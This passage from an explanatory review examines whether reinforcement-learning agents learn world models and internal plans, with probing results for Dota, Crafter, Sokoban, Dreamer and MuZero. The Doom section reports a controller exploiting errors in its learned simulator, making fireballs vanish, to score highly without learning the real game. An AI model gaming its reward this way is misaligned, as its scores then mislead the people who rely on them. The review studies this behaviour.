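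Facts about the future need more caution because much of the game stays the same over the interval being predicted. The agent received 15 frames a second, so 20 frames are at most 1.3 seconds. If a flag's status lasted ten seconds on average and was equally likely to change at any moment, it would stay the same for 1.3 seconds about 88 percent of the time. A probe could then predict the flag's future status well by decoding its current status. Cases in which the status changes during the interval are more revealing.

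Jaderberg and colleagues concluded that the agent acquired these concepts purely through reinforcement learning. That is partly fair, since nobody trained the agent to answer the questions. However, the network also trained on two extra tasks, predicting upcoming reward and controlling changes in the pixels. The rewards covered 13 kinds of events, including a teammate or an opponent picking up the flag. Encoding who has the flag directly helps an agent whose rewards depend on it. This fits the Atari results well enough. Networks seem to learn the facts that affect reward, and a game with more such facts produces a richer representation.

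### Predicting a game minutes in advance

Raiman, Zhang and Wolski (2019), in *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five*, looked much further into the future. OpenAI Five is a set of five networks that together play one team in Dota 2, a game that lasts about 40 minutes and in which each team tries to destroy the other's buildings. It received lists of facts about the game instead of pixels. The researchers trained decoders to predict from a network's memory whether and when certain events would happen, such as the player destroying a tower. The target value for an event T steps away was

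γᵀ, with γ = 1 − 1/900

The game advanced about 7.5 steps per second, so the target was about 0.61 for an event a minute away and 0 for an event that never happened.

The decoders could predict some objectives 30 to 90 seconds before the team reached them. In one game against the world champions, they predicted an attack on the towers in the middle of the map, and 55 seconds later the team was about to carry it out. In another game, the decoders stopped predicting an attack on a tower when an enemy came to defend it. Memories from later in training supported earlier and more accurate predictions, so the predictions must have relied partly on information in the agents' memories.

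But the decoders may have done much of the predicting themselves, since they were small neural networks, not linear probes. An attentive spectator can also guess that five players walking toward a tower will attack it. Comparing these decoders with one given only the current facts of the game would show how much the agent's memory adds. The training also wasn't entirely on reward. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports that the prediction of who would win had a very small influence on the agent's weights, though the other predictions had none.

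Even a successful decoder would leave open what kind of prediction the agent had made. A memory that records "heading for the middle tower" allows a good forecast of the agent's own behavior, but it doesn't require a model of how the game will respond. (Work on the puzzle game Sokoban, including *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), uses linear probes for future moves.)

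### Changing one item in Crafter

In *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (October 2026), Naderi, Akherati and Chen used an agent's own value estimate instead of a probe. They trained the agent with PPO on Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional relative of Minecraft in which the player gathers materials, makes tools and tries to survive. The agent receives a reward of 1 the first time it completes each of 22 achievements, and gains or loses 0.1 for each unit of health it gains or loses. Some achievements depend on others. For example, collecting iron requires a stone pickaxe, and collecting a diamond requires an iron pickaxe.

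The agent received symbols describing its inventory and the squares around it, not pixels, so the study can't show whether an agent could learn the same things from a screen. But altering symbols is much cleaner than blurring part of an image, because the experimenter can replace a diamond with stone and change nothing else.

For the diamond test, the researchers made four versions of a scene, with and without the diamond and with and without the iron pickaxe. If the value estimate reflects the rule, it should be highest for the version with both. They ran the same test for iron and the stone pickaxe. For plants, which the player can eat only when they are ripe, they compared a ripe plant with an unripe one.

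| Test | Scenes | Expected version had the highest value | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond with iron pickaxe | 3,483 | 95.61% | 25% |
| Iron with stone pickaxe | 6,567 | 87.67% | 25% |
| Ripe plant | 1,883 | 99.31% | 50% |

The chance levels are what a random ranking of four or two versions would achieve. A very simple rule could do much better. If the estimate added 0.6 for a diamond and 0.1 for an iron pickaxe, without regard to whether they occurred together, the version with both would come first every time. To rule this out, one can calculate

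V(both) − V(diamond only) − V(pickaxe only) + V(neither)

which is zero for any estimate that just adds the two items up, and positive if the combination is worth more than the sum of its parts.

Another result suggests the simple rule is probably wrong. A fuller inventory generally lowered the value estimate. When the researchers swapped the inventories of an early and a late scene from the same episode, the late inventory lowered the value in both scenes in 89.1 percent of 10,000 episodes. Each achievement is rewarded only once, so for an agent without memory, a full inventory is a sign that little reward remains. An iron pickaxe probably also lowers the value when there is no diamond. If so, a diamond must make the pickaxe valuable, and the estimate responds to the combination of the two.

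Naderi and colleagues also tested whether the agent valued water more when it was thirsty. They measured how much the agent's value estimate rose when water was in view, for each combination of high or low health and high or low drink. The rise with low health and no drink was positive and the largest of the four in 82.25 percent of scenes. A similar test with food gave 83.24 percent. If the four rises were independent random numbers centered on zero, the figure would be about 23 percent.

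They conclude that the value function forms a world model. The evidence shows that the value estimate depends on the right facts in roughly the right combinations, not just on the sight of a diamond, but it doesn't show that the agent predicts what happens next. All the diamond scenes came from the moment just before the agent collected its first diamond, when it was facing the diamond with the pickaxe in its inventory, one action away from the reward. During training, that combination had been followed by a reward of 1, and a value estimate adjusts toward the rewards that follow. Four stored numbers, one for each combination of diamond and pickaxe being present or absent, would pass the test without containing any information about the next scene, such as which square replaces the diamond.

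The timing of this result during training supports the same conclusion. The value estimates began to follow the expected order reliably as the agent became successful at collecting the item. An agent that learned to predict the effects of its actions could also have learned from failures, by observing that hitting a diamond without the right pickaxe has no effect.

Stone is an exception. Collecting it requires a wood pickaxe, so, as in the diamond test, the agent's value estimate for stone should be higher with the pickaxe than without it. Naderi and colleagues report that it is typically lower, which they attribute to stone being so common and to the strong effect of the inventory. The agent collected stone in practically every episode, so its policy clearly handled the pickaxe rule. The value estimate doesn't show this because it measures how much reward is left rather than what the player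 can do.

The same explanation covers the agent's strangest habit, walking into lava, which ended 69 percent of its episodes. The agent loses 0.1 reward when its health drops and earns 0.1 when it recovers, but the later reward is discounted, so staying alive can have a slightly negative value once most achievements are done. Death by lava carries no penalty. Naderi and colleagues suggest that the agent recognized that its health was about to decline. It may have, but an agent that had simply received more reward in training after stepping into lava would behave the same way. When they trained another agent with a penalty of 2 for dying, the habit disappeared.

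There are also narrower limits. The main results come from one trained agent. The diamond scenes all come from the 35 percent of episodes in which it succeeded, so they leave out any diamonds it failed to recognize as collectible. In PPO, the policy chooses actions without using the value estimate, which only guides training, so even a perfect world model in the value estimate would not necessarily affect how the agent plays.

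An experimenter would need to look at something other than reward to find out whether the agent predicts the effects of its actions. In Crafter, hitting stone removes it and adds it to the inventory only if the agent has a wood pickaxe. The experimenter could train a probe on such scenes to predict, from the agent's hidden activity, whether the square ahead is about to change, then test it on iron and diamonds, which were not in its training scenes. A probe that had only learned to combine "stone" with "wood pickaxe" would fail this test. If the probe succeeded, and did much better than the same probe on an untrained network, the agent would probably have a general representation of what its next action will do.

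## Sokoban: plans found inside an agent with no built-in model

The most detailed search for plans inside a model-free agent has used Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets on a walled board. Most of the studies use 8-by-8 boards with four boxes and four targets.

The player can push a box but can't pull it, and can't push two boxes at once. A box in a corner stays there for good, because the player can't get behind it. A box against an unbroken outer wall can only slide along that wall, so if there is no target beside the wall, the player can no longer win. One careless push can make a level unwinnable while the player still has many moves available. A player who always pushes the nearest box to the nearest target will often block the way to another box.

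### An agent that does better with extra time

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained a recurrent agent on reward alone, using 900,000 Sokoban levels. They called its network a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC. It has a stack of layers, each with a memory arranged as a grid that matches the layout of the board. At every update, a cell in the grid combines its own contents with those of nearby cells and with the current image. The best version, DRC(3,3), has three layers and runs the whole stack three times before each move:

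sₜ = f(f(f(sₜ₋₁, iₜ), iₜ), iₜ)

where s is the memory, i is the processed image, and f is one pass through the three layers. The memory then carries over to the next move. Nothing in this design simulates the game, but the repeated passes would allow the network to build up a plan gradually.

After a billion steps of training, the DRC agent solved 99 percent of levels it had never seen. In the same setup, an ordinary convolutional network solved 92 percent, and an agent with a built-in learned model solved 84 percent. When the researchers increased the number of boxes from four to seven, the DRC's performance fell by only 3.5 percent.

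In the most suggestive test, Guez and colleagues made the trained agent do nothing for up to ten steps at the start of a level while its network kept running on the same image. This raised the share of medium-difficulty levels it solved by about 5 percent. A simpler recurrent network did not benefit. The agent was evidently computing something useful during the extra steps, because a fixed rule from screen to action would gain nothing from receiving the same screen again. It may have been computing a plan, but a network that is slow to process the board for any other reason would also benefit.

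The agent also gains extra time to plan by walking in circles. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* reports that a DRC sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, although every step slightly reduces its reward. Most of these circles begin in the first five steps of a level, and forcing the agent to wait six steps at the start removed about 75 percent of the early ones. Agents trained with the option to stand still, at a smaller penalty than moving, replaced much of the walking with standing still.

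### Planning without an explicit model

Researchers usually say that an agent plans when it tries out actions in a world model before choosing one, which excludes model-free agents from the start. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a working definition that applies to both kinds. An agent plans if it

- forms plans, meaning sequences of possible future actions,
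- evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and
- chooses its actions under their influence.

The definition doesn't specify how the agent predicts the consequences. An agent can meet it without a full predictive model, but the difference is smaller in Sokoban than in most games because only the player moves anything. The starting board and the player's moves determine where every box will be.

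Bush and colleagues trained a DRC(3,3) for 250 million steps, after which it solved 97.3 percent of new levels. They then looked for each part of the definition in turn.

### Reading the plan one square at a time

They guessed that the agent would store its plan as a map, with information about each square in the matching cell of the grid. They labeled every square with two facts, the direction from which the player will next step onto it and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. Each label has five possible values: up, down, left, right and never. Nobody can label a square correctly until the level is over, because the labels depend on what the agent goes on to do.

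Each of the main probes had only 160 weights and received the 32 numbers that one layer held for one square. The researchers trained the probes on 3,000 games and tested them on 1,000 games from separate levels. They also tried probes that received a 3 by 3 patch of squares. As a baseline, they trained probes of both sizes on the raw input instead of the layer's numbers. The table shows F1 scores averaged over the five answers, so that the very common answer "never" doesn't dominate.

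| What the probe received | Player's step, one square | Player's step, 3 × 3 | Box push, one square | Box push, 3 × 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw input | 0.23 | 0.46 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| Layer 1 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Layer 2 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Layer 3 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.94 |

The baseline for single squares is easy to beat, because the raw input for one square shows only whether it contains a wall, a box, a target or the player, which is almost no help in predicting a route. An untrained network would be a fairer comparison, because its activity at one square also depends on the surrounding squares. Still, a route in Sokoban depends on most of the board, and a probe with 160 weights and no access to the rest of the board can't work one out, so the network must have done that already. The larger patch also helped the probes of the network much less than it helped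 the baseline, which suggests that the information about each square is in its own cell.

A probe can't work out which way a box will leave a square twenty moves from now by applying a simple formula to the present state, as it could for the future position of a ball in free flight. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* reports that a similar probe on another DRC predicted at least 90 percent of box moves 50 steps ahead.

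### How the plan forms

When the probes' outputs are drawn as arrows on the board, they usually form connected paths from boxes to targets. Bush and colleagues tracked how these arrows changed from one pass of the network to the next. Some paths grew forward from a box and others backward from a target until they met, and several grew at once. This resembles bidirectional search, an efficient standard method for finding routes.

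The paths also changed when they would not have worked. In one level, the network first planned to push a box down through a corridor to a nearby target by the shortest route. The box would have blocked the corridor, so the player could not have got behind it or reached another box. Over the following passes, the arrows moved to a longer route that worked. In other levels, the researchers made walls appear or disappear during play, and the plan adapted. These are selected examples, mostly from levels hand-designed by the researchers, so they show that the network can revise a plan for good reason but not how often it does.

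Measurements over many games support the idea that the plan improves gradually. When the researchers made the agent wait for five steps, which gave the network 15 extra passes, the plan that the probes decoded matched the agent's later behavior increasingly well. The circles that the other DRC walked also fit this idea. According to *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, the decoded plan scored about 51 percent when a circle began, compared with 68 percent at similar moments in other games, and it then improved faster than usual. The agent seems to walk in circles when its plan isn't ready.

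### Writing in a different plan

To find out whether the agent acts on this plan, Bush and colleagues tried to change it. Each probe has a list of 32 weights for each answer, and adding that list to a cell pushes the cell toward that answer:

g′ = g + w

where g is the cell's activity and w is the list of weights for, say, "never" or "down".

The researchers built levels with a short route and a long one. Without intervention, the agent took the short route. They then wrote "never" into squares along the short route and wrote a direction into a single square to start the agent on the long one. The routes were for the player in half of the levels and for a box in the other half. Each type had 200 levels, all rotations and reflections of 25 designs. An intervention counted as a success only if the agent went on to solve the level by the long route. For comparison, they also added random lists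 of weights of about the same size.

| Layer changed | Player's route: probe weights | Player's route: random weights | Box's route: probe weights | Box's route: random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random changes worked surprisingly often, perhaps because almost any disturbance on the short route can put the agent off it. Their success varied widely from one random list to the next. Changes made with the probe weights worked much more often in every layer. The researchers had written in only the first step of the long route, so the network had to work out the rest. In the examples they illustrated, the decoded plan changed to a complete path along the long route. This is close to the kind of evidence needed to settle the Space Invaders claim.

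The results are weaker on ordinary difficult levels. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, changing a box's planned direction altered its movement as intended in 49.3 percent of cases, and changing the player's planned direction worked in only 7.1 percent. This is partly because many of the new directions were bad moves, and the network often did not push a box to where it would get stuck. When the researchers tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any that avoided an obvious dead end worked, the figure for boxes rose to 82.5 percent. They also changed only one square at a time, so the rest of the plan contradicted the change.

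Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, checked these findings by giving a group of AI research agents the game, a trained Sokoban agent and the question of whether it forms plans, but not the 2025 paper's results. The research agents recovered 75.8 percent of the paper's findings on average. They did best on the probing results but did not discover that the Sokoban agent searches from both ends. Chung worked on both studies. The language models may also have been trained on the 2025 paper, but other research systems built on the same models recovered at most 19.2 percent, so memory alone probably doesn't explain the result.

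### A map without a timetable

One result fits less well with the ordinary idea of a plan. Bush and colleagues also trained probes to predict the agent's action a set number of steps ahead, from 1 to 10. Each probe received a layer's activity for the entire board and had 10,240 weights, 64 times as many as a single-square probe. Even so, these probes did only slightly better than probes of the raw input.

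The researchers think this is because the agent stores its plan as a map of which way things will move at each square, rather than as a list of moves such as "left, left, up, right". The map may contain paths for four boxes and for the player, and it is usually unclear which path the agent will follow first. The probes could still get some information about upcoming actions from the map, which would explain their small advantage.

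So the agent is much better at representing where things will go than when. In this respect its plan differs from a predictive model, which would give the board after each successive move. Someone with only the agent's map would have to work out the order of the moves before they could say what the board will look like in ten steps.

An earlier comparison of several agents suggests the same conclusion. In *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024) trained networks to predict an agent's next five actions in Sokoban, counting a prediction as correct only if all five were right. For MuZero, which searches through possible futures in a learned model, accuracy was 40 percent when the predictor received only the current board and action, and 87 percent when it also received MuZero's top-ranked simulated future. Giving the predictor an agent's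 hidden activity improved accuracy only moderately for a DRC, and also for IMPALA, which the researchers had chosen as an example of an agent that doesn't plan.

Chung and colleagues offered two explanations for the moderate gains. The hidden activity might contain plans, or it might just describe the present board in a form that is easier to learn from. The later probes show that a DRC contains plans, but they don't show that plans caused the gain in this experiment. MuZero also had an advantage in the comparison because its simulated future lists actions in order, which is what the predictor had to produce. The label "non-planning" may also be wrong for IMPALA. Bush and colleagues found preliminary signs of the same kind of plan in an agent trained with the IMPALA method, whose network has 24 blocks of layers and no memory. Probes for box pushes in this network improved over roughly the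 first ten blocks, as if each block were equivalent to one pass.

### The circuit that carries the plan

Probes show that the network contains a plan, but not how it computes the plan. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker et al., 2025) examines the weights of a DRC directly. Each of the network's three layers holds 32 numbers for every square of the board, and a channel is the grid of values that one of these numbers takes across the board. Of the 96 channels, all of which the researchers inspected, 59 carry parts of the plan. For example, a high value at a square in a "box right" channel means that a box on that square will go right.

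To test these labels, the researchers erased what a channel had stored from earlier steps and let the network recompute it from the current observation. Erasing the 59 path channels lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6 percent, compared with 10.5 percent for the other 37 channels. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels, to match the size of the other group, still lowered it by 41.3 percent. The researchers also edited the channels to make the agent take a different action. This worked 86.3 percent of the time with the box channels and 53.2 percent with the player's channels, compared with at best 82.5 and 20.7 percent using the earlier probes. Some of the probes' weight was on channels that merely correlate with the plan.

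The network builds the plan in a fairly simple way, by extending it from both ends. Suppose a box is in column 2 of an empty row and a target is in column 6. The network first activates the "right" channel at column 2 and at column 5, from which a push to the right would put the box on the target. One set of weights then copies the activity at column 2 forward one square, to column 3, and another copies the activity at column 5 back one square, to column 4, which completes the path.

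If there is a wall in column 4, the network puts a negative value there. The weights that extend paths backward then carry the negative value back toward the box and erase the path, which lets an alternative form. Other weights make the directions at each square compete, so that the strongest suppresses the rest. When Taufeeque and colleagues removed the connections between two competing directions, both paths stayed active. The researchers found the same extension and competition mechanisms in four other networks they had trained separately.

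The researchers describe the extension weights as part of a learned transition model, which seems right. The weights encode that a push to the right moves a box one square to the right, and the network applies them everywhere on the board. This is general knowledge of what an action does, which the Crafter experiments could not demonstrate. It also applies beyond the boards the agent trained on. After the researchers multiplied the extension weights by 1.4 so that longer paths would hold together, the agent solved a level of 40 by 40 squares.

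The evidence is less clear on whether the agent evaluates its plans, the second part of the definition. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* had found no sign that the network estimates a value for each plan and picks the highest, but reported low confidence in that negative result. The competition between directions is a crude way of choosing among plans. The activity along a path doesn't reflect the penalty for each step. A short path usually wins because it connects the box to the target sooner, and the researchers used this to make the agent take the longer of two paths. The network checks whether a route is blocked and whether it reaches a target, which are real consequences of the plan, but it doesn't seem to add up the reward the plan would bring.

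### From boxes to invaders

The Sokoban results refute the general claim that agents trained on reward can learn only to react to the screen. They are much weaker evidence about whether the Atari agents form similar plans.

The agent that Bush and colleagues studied received a symbol for each square, marking it as one of seven types, so it never had to recognize a box. This is probably the least serious difference. The original DRC learned from images, and the one Taufeeque and colleagues studied received one colored pixel per square, which is almost as easy to interpret as a symbol. Guez and colleagues also trained DRCs on five Atari games and got the best published scores at the time on three, but scores can't show whether the agents planned.

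The difference between the networks matters more. A DRC keeps a cell for each part of the board and repeatedly passes information between neighbors, which suits a puzzle in which boxes move from square to square. The Deep Q-Network has no memory beyond its four frames, and it first combines distant parts of the screen in a layer of 512 units that has no grid on which to extend paths forward and backward. The games also train agents differently. Sokoban has so many layouts that memorized routes are nearly useless, whereas Space Invaders always begins with the same shields and formation, so an agent can get far with habits that fit them.

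In Sokoban the whole board is also visible. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues, 2025) instead studied model-free agents that searched for food in an arena of 96 by 96 squares while seeing only a 9-by-11 window. The agents first explored in widening loops and later returned to food patches by direct routes, which requires memory of places out of view. But remembering where food is doesn't require predicting what will happen there. In some experiments the researchers also trained the network to output its position, so those agents did not learn from reward alone.

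The largest difference between Sokoban and a game like Space Invaders is that nothing in Sokoban moves unless the player moves it, so the agent has to predict only the effects of its own actions and can ignore timing. Whether a shot hits a moving invader depends on timing, which the Sokoban plan represents poorly.

Bush and colleagues made a first attempt to find plans in an agent playing a game with moving enemies, a small version of Pac-Man in which ghosts chase the player. The probe that had worked for the player's steps in Sokoban found little. After some experimentation, the researchers had more success with a probe for the squares the player would visit in the next 16 steps, though its scores were relatively low. The decoded paths often led toward a power pill or a ghost the player could eat, and the agent changed large parts of them as it went. These paths show where the player is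 heading, but the researchers did not probe for where the ghosts would go, which is the closest counterpart to predicting an invader's position.

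## Agents with a learned simulator: how accurate the simulator is

Researchers can run a model-based agent's simulator, the part that predicts the game, and compare its predictions with the real game. Many papers instead report how well the agent plays after training in the simulator. This is weaker evidence of accuracy, because an agent can play well with a simulator that is wrong about much of the game.

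### A compressor, a predictor and a controller

In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) built an agent from three parts and trained them one after another. They began with a top-down racing game with a different track every time. For training data, they recorded 10,000 episodes of random driving.

The first part, a compressor, reduces each frame to 32 numbers, called z. A second network redraws the frame from z. Training makes the redrawn frame as close as possible to the original.

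The second part is a predictor, a recurrent network with a memory, h. At each step it takes in the current z and the action a, and it puts out a probability distribution for the next z:

P(zₜ₊₁ | aₜ, zₜ, hₜ)

The predictor needs to output a distribution because some events are unpredictable, such as whether a monster will shoot. In the racing game, the compressor and the predictor learn nothing about reward.

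The third part is the controller, which computes the action as a weighted sum:

a = W[z, h] + b

The controller has only 867 weights, while the compressor has more than 4 million. Ha and Schmidhuber optimized the controller's weights with an evolutionary method, which tries many sets of weights and makes new sets from those that score best.

With only z as input, the controller averaged 632 points, and the car wobbled and missed sharp corners. With both z and h, it averaged 906, just above the 900 that counts as solving the game. Ha and Schmidhuber explain that h contains information about what will probably happen next, so the controller can react to the future without simulating it. But z describes a single frame, so h also adds information about the car's speed, and some or all of the improvement may come from better information about the present. Testing a controller that receives z from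 several successive frames, but not h, would help distinguish the two explanations.

### Fireballs that never come

In their second experiment, Ha and Schmidhuber replaced the game with the simulator. They used a task from the shooting game Doom in which the player dodges fireballs from monsters across a room. The score is the number of steps the player survives, up to 2,100 (about a minute), and an average of 750 counts as solving the task.

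The predictor again learned from 10,000 recorded episodes of random play, and this time it also learned to predict whether the player would die in the next frame. The controller could then train entirely inside the simulator. The simulator reproduced much of the game correctly. The player moved left when the controller chose left and stopped at the walls, and several fireballs could fly at once, each on its own path. But the simulator did not keep track of how many monsters there were.

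In early runs, the controller found a way to move that kept the simulated monsters from ever shooting. If a fireball began to form, the controller could make it disappear by moving in a certain way. Neither strategy works in Doom. The controller had found states in which the simulator was wrong, and its training didn't discourage it from going there because it earned the same reward whether it survived through skill or through a simulator error. The controller also received the simulator's memory h as an input, which Ha and Schmidhuber compare to giving a player access to the internal memory of the game engine.

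Their remedy was to make the simulator more random, using a setting called temperature, τ. At τ = 1, the simulator draws the next z from the distribution it has learned. Lower temperatures favor the likeliest outcome, and higher ones make unlikely outcomes more common. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the odds against a monster shooting at the next step are 9 to 1. The temperature changes them to

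9^(1/τ) to 1

which is 81 to 1 at τ = 0.5 and about 3.5 billion to 1 at τ = 0.1. In the experiment, monsters at τ = 0.1 never managed to shoot, whatever the controller did. The table gives the average number of steps survived, with the spread between episodes.

| Temperature in training | Score in the simulator | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
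| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random play | – | 210 ± 108 |

At the two lowest temperatures, the controller scored almost perfectly in the simulator but slightly worse than random play in the real game. An agent's score inside its own simulator is therefore no evidence that the simulator is accurate, and a very high score may even suggest that it is inaccurate.

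A controller trained in the simulator at τ = 1.15, without ever playing Doom, survived longer in the real game than the best entry on the public leaderboard, which averaged 820, so the simulator must have captured much of how fireballs move. But τ = 1.15 made the simulator more random than its training data, and Ha and Schmidhuber could identify it as the best temperature only by testing the controllers in the real game.

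They also proposed a more general remedy for harder games, which is to let the trained controller play the real game, add the new recordings to the data, retrain the simulator and repeat. The simulator then trains on data from the situations the controller seeks out.

### Dreamer: practice on imagined play

The Dreamer agents work in this way. *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2020) describes the second version, DreamerV2. Its simulator computes one version of each state using the current frame and predicts another from only its memory and the last action. Training makes the two versions more alike, mostly by improving the prediction. Once the predictions are good enough, the simulator can continue without frames. It also learns to predict the reward and whether the game is about to end.

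The agent then practices on imagined play. Each sequence starts from a state that occurred in real play and continues for 15 steps. The actor, which is the agent's policy, chooses each action, and the simulator gives the next state and the reward. The critic learns to estimate values from these predicted rewards. In its simplest form, the target for the first state is

r̂₁ + γr̂₂ + … + γ¹⁴r̂₁₅ + γ¹⁵v

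where r̂ is a predicted reward and v is the critic's estimate for the state at the end. The Deep Q-Network's target has a similar form, but its rewards come from the real game. The simulator doesn't draw any images during practice, so a single graphics processor can run 2,500 sequences at once. Meanwhile, the agent goes on playing the real game, which provides new data for the simulator.

DreamerV2 was the first agent to reach human-level scores on a standard set of 55 Atari games by learning its behavior entirely inside a separately trained simulator. Hafner and colleagues say this demonstrates that the simulator is highly accurate. The scores are stronger evidence of an accurate model than a model-free agent's would be, because the actor learned only from the simulator's predictions. But those predictions had to be accurate for only 15 steps, or about a second of play if each action lasts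 the usual four frames, and they always started from a real game situation. If the actor learned to exploit an error in the simulator, its next real games would produce the data to correct it. A simulator that is accurate for about a second at a time, in situations the agent often encounters, would be enough to explain the scores.

*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) introduced the next version, which was the first to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch, without human data or a curriculum. The researchers also tested which training signals shaped its internal representation. In some runs they blocked the influence of reward and value predictions, and in others that of image reconstruction. The agent depended mostly on image reconstruction. This agrees with the Atari probes by Anand and colleagues, in which a network trained to predict frames encoded far more of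 the game state than one trained on reward.

### MuZero: predicting reward instead of the screen

MuZero's simulator never has to predict a screen. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, built it from three functions:

- s⁰ = h(o) turns the recent observations into a hidden state.
- (rᵏ, sᵏ) = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ) takes a hidden state and an imagined action, and gives a predicted reward and the next hidden state.
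- (pᵏ, vᵏ) = f(sᵏ) gives a policy and a value estimate for a hidden state.

In training, the network takes a stretch of recorded play and applies g to five actions in a row. The training error measures how far the predicted rewards, values and policies are from their targets at each step. It does not compare hidden states with the true state of the game. In Breakout, for example, the displayed score has no effect on later rewards, so training does not push MuZero to track it. Schrittwieser and colleagues write that the agent can invent whatever internal rules make its planning most accurate.

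To choose a move, MuZero searches a tree of predicted futures, using its policy to guide which actions it tries and its value estimates to score the outcomes. It simulates 50 futures per decision in Atari and 800 in board games, then favors the action the search tried most often. MuZero therefore acts on its predictions, which researchers have struggled to show for model-free agents.

MuZero beat the best earlier model-free agent in 42 of 57 Atari games. In Go, searching with its learned model worked as well as searching with the real rules, even when it had 10 seconds per move instead of the 0.1 seconds it had in training. In Atari, more search helped only a little, and the benefit leveled off at about 100 simulations. MuZero also played well there when it picked moves directly from the policy, without searching. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the model may be less accurate in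 Atari than in Go, and that by the end of training the policy alone provided most of the benefit of searching.

### What MuZero's model predicts well and badly

He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, measured the model's accuracy at its own task. They trained 20 agents on Breakout and 30 each on two simpler tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and landing a spacecraft. From many states, they compared the rewards that a sequence of actions would really earn with the rewards the model predicted:

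error = | (r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …) − (r̂₀ + γr̂₁ + γ²r̂₂ + …) |

Even for the actions MuZero itself would take, the model was not fully accurate. Its error was close to zero one or two steps ahead but grew with each further step. The researchers tested it only as far ahead as it had predicted in training, which was five steps in Breakout and ten in the other tasks.

They then tried every possible sequence of four actions in Breakout and the landing task, and every sequence of eight in the balancing task, and ranked the sequences by how likely MuZero was to choose them. In all three tasks, the less likely the sequence, the larger the error. This pattern seemed to get clearer with training, perhaps because the agent's behavior became more uniform and the data less varied.

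This is a serious limitation for a predictive model, because planning requires predicting what would happen if the agent did something else. It also makes better play harder to discover. When He and colleagues used a model from early in training to evaluate the same agent's later, better policy, the errors were large in the two simpler tasks. The effect was weaker in Breakout, possibly because five steps are too few for the policies to earn different rewards.

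One experiment tested the model without help from the rest of the network by replacing the value estimates in the search with random play inside the model. In one version, the search also ran without the policy's suggestions and explored all actions equally. That version failed completely in the landing task and in Breakout. With the policy's suggestions restored, searching improved play in the two simpler tasks, though much less than searching with the real game did. In Breakout, it never did better than the policy alone.

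The failure in Breakout is hard to interpret because removing the policy's suggestions hurt search with the learned model no more than search with the real game. Searching without those suggestions may simply be a bad way to play Breakout. The simpler tasks are better evidence because the suggestions mattered more there for search with the learned model than for search with the real game. In the balancing task, He and colleagues confirmed that the suggestions kept the search on sequences that the model predicts well. MuZero's policy thus compensates for its model's errors. This works as long as the policy already gives the best move a high probability.

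To see what MuZero's hidden states contain, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, trained it with a decoder that redraws the screen from the hidden state. This training favored hidden states from which the decoder could recover the screen, so the results may overstate how much an ordinary MuZero encodes. The agent's scores hardly changed in most of the games.

In Go and Gomoku, the decoder placed the stones correctly. In Breakout, it generally got the outlines of objects right but left out the ball, even when it was only redrawing the current screen. The agent probably did represent the ball, since it averaged 359 points, which is hardly possible without information about where the ball is. The decoder probably left the ball out because it covers only about two of the 9,216 pixels in the shrunken image, so omitting it added almost nothing to the training error.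 The same problem affects any simulator trained to reproduce images, since the objects that matter most in these games are often the smallest.

When the researchers ran the model more than five steps ahead, the number used in training, its predictions for the Atari games got worse. Small moving objects blurred or vanished. Its predictions for the board games also blurred, but much more slowly.

Guei and colleagues also looked at why MuZero plays so well despite these errors. A search averages the values of many imagined positions, and in Go the overestimates and underestimates partly canceled out. In Gomoku, the search sometimes continued past the end of the game or put a stone on an occupied point. The decoded boards then became blurry, but the value estimates still gave the right winner for about ten moves after the game ended. Averaging did not prevent scores from falling in Breakout and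 Ms. Pac-Man when the agent simulated thousands of futures per decision, possibly because errors built up over longer predictions.

### Probing two simulators of Atari games

In *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, Zhang probed two simulators that do predict the screen, IRIS and DIAMOND. IRIS divides each image into a 4-by-4 grid and describes each cell with one of 512 codes. A transformer, the type of network used in language models, then predicts the codes for the next frame. DIAMOND starts from random noise and removes it in stages until a picture of the next frame remains.

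Zhang took 10,000 frames each of Breakout and Pong and trained linear probes to read positions from each layer. The measure is the share of variance explained:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared distances from the average)

A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always predicts the average scores 0. A probe that fits its training frames too closely can score below 0. The table gives the Breakout results for the best layer of each simulator.

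| What the probe received | Ball's column | Ball's height | Paddle | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRIS | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| DIAMOND | 0.81 | 0.57 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Raw pixels | −1.31 | −0.48 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Untrained network | −1.21 | −1.22 | −1.14 | −1.18 |

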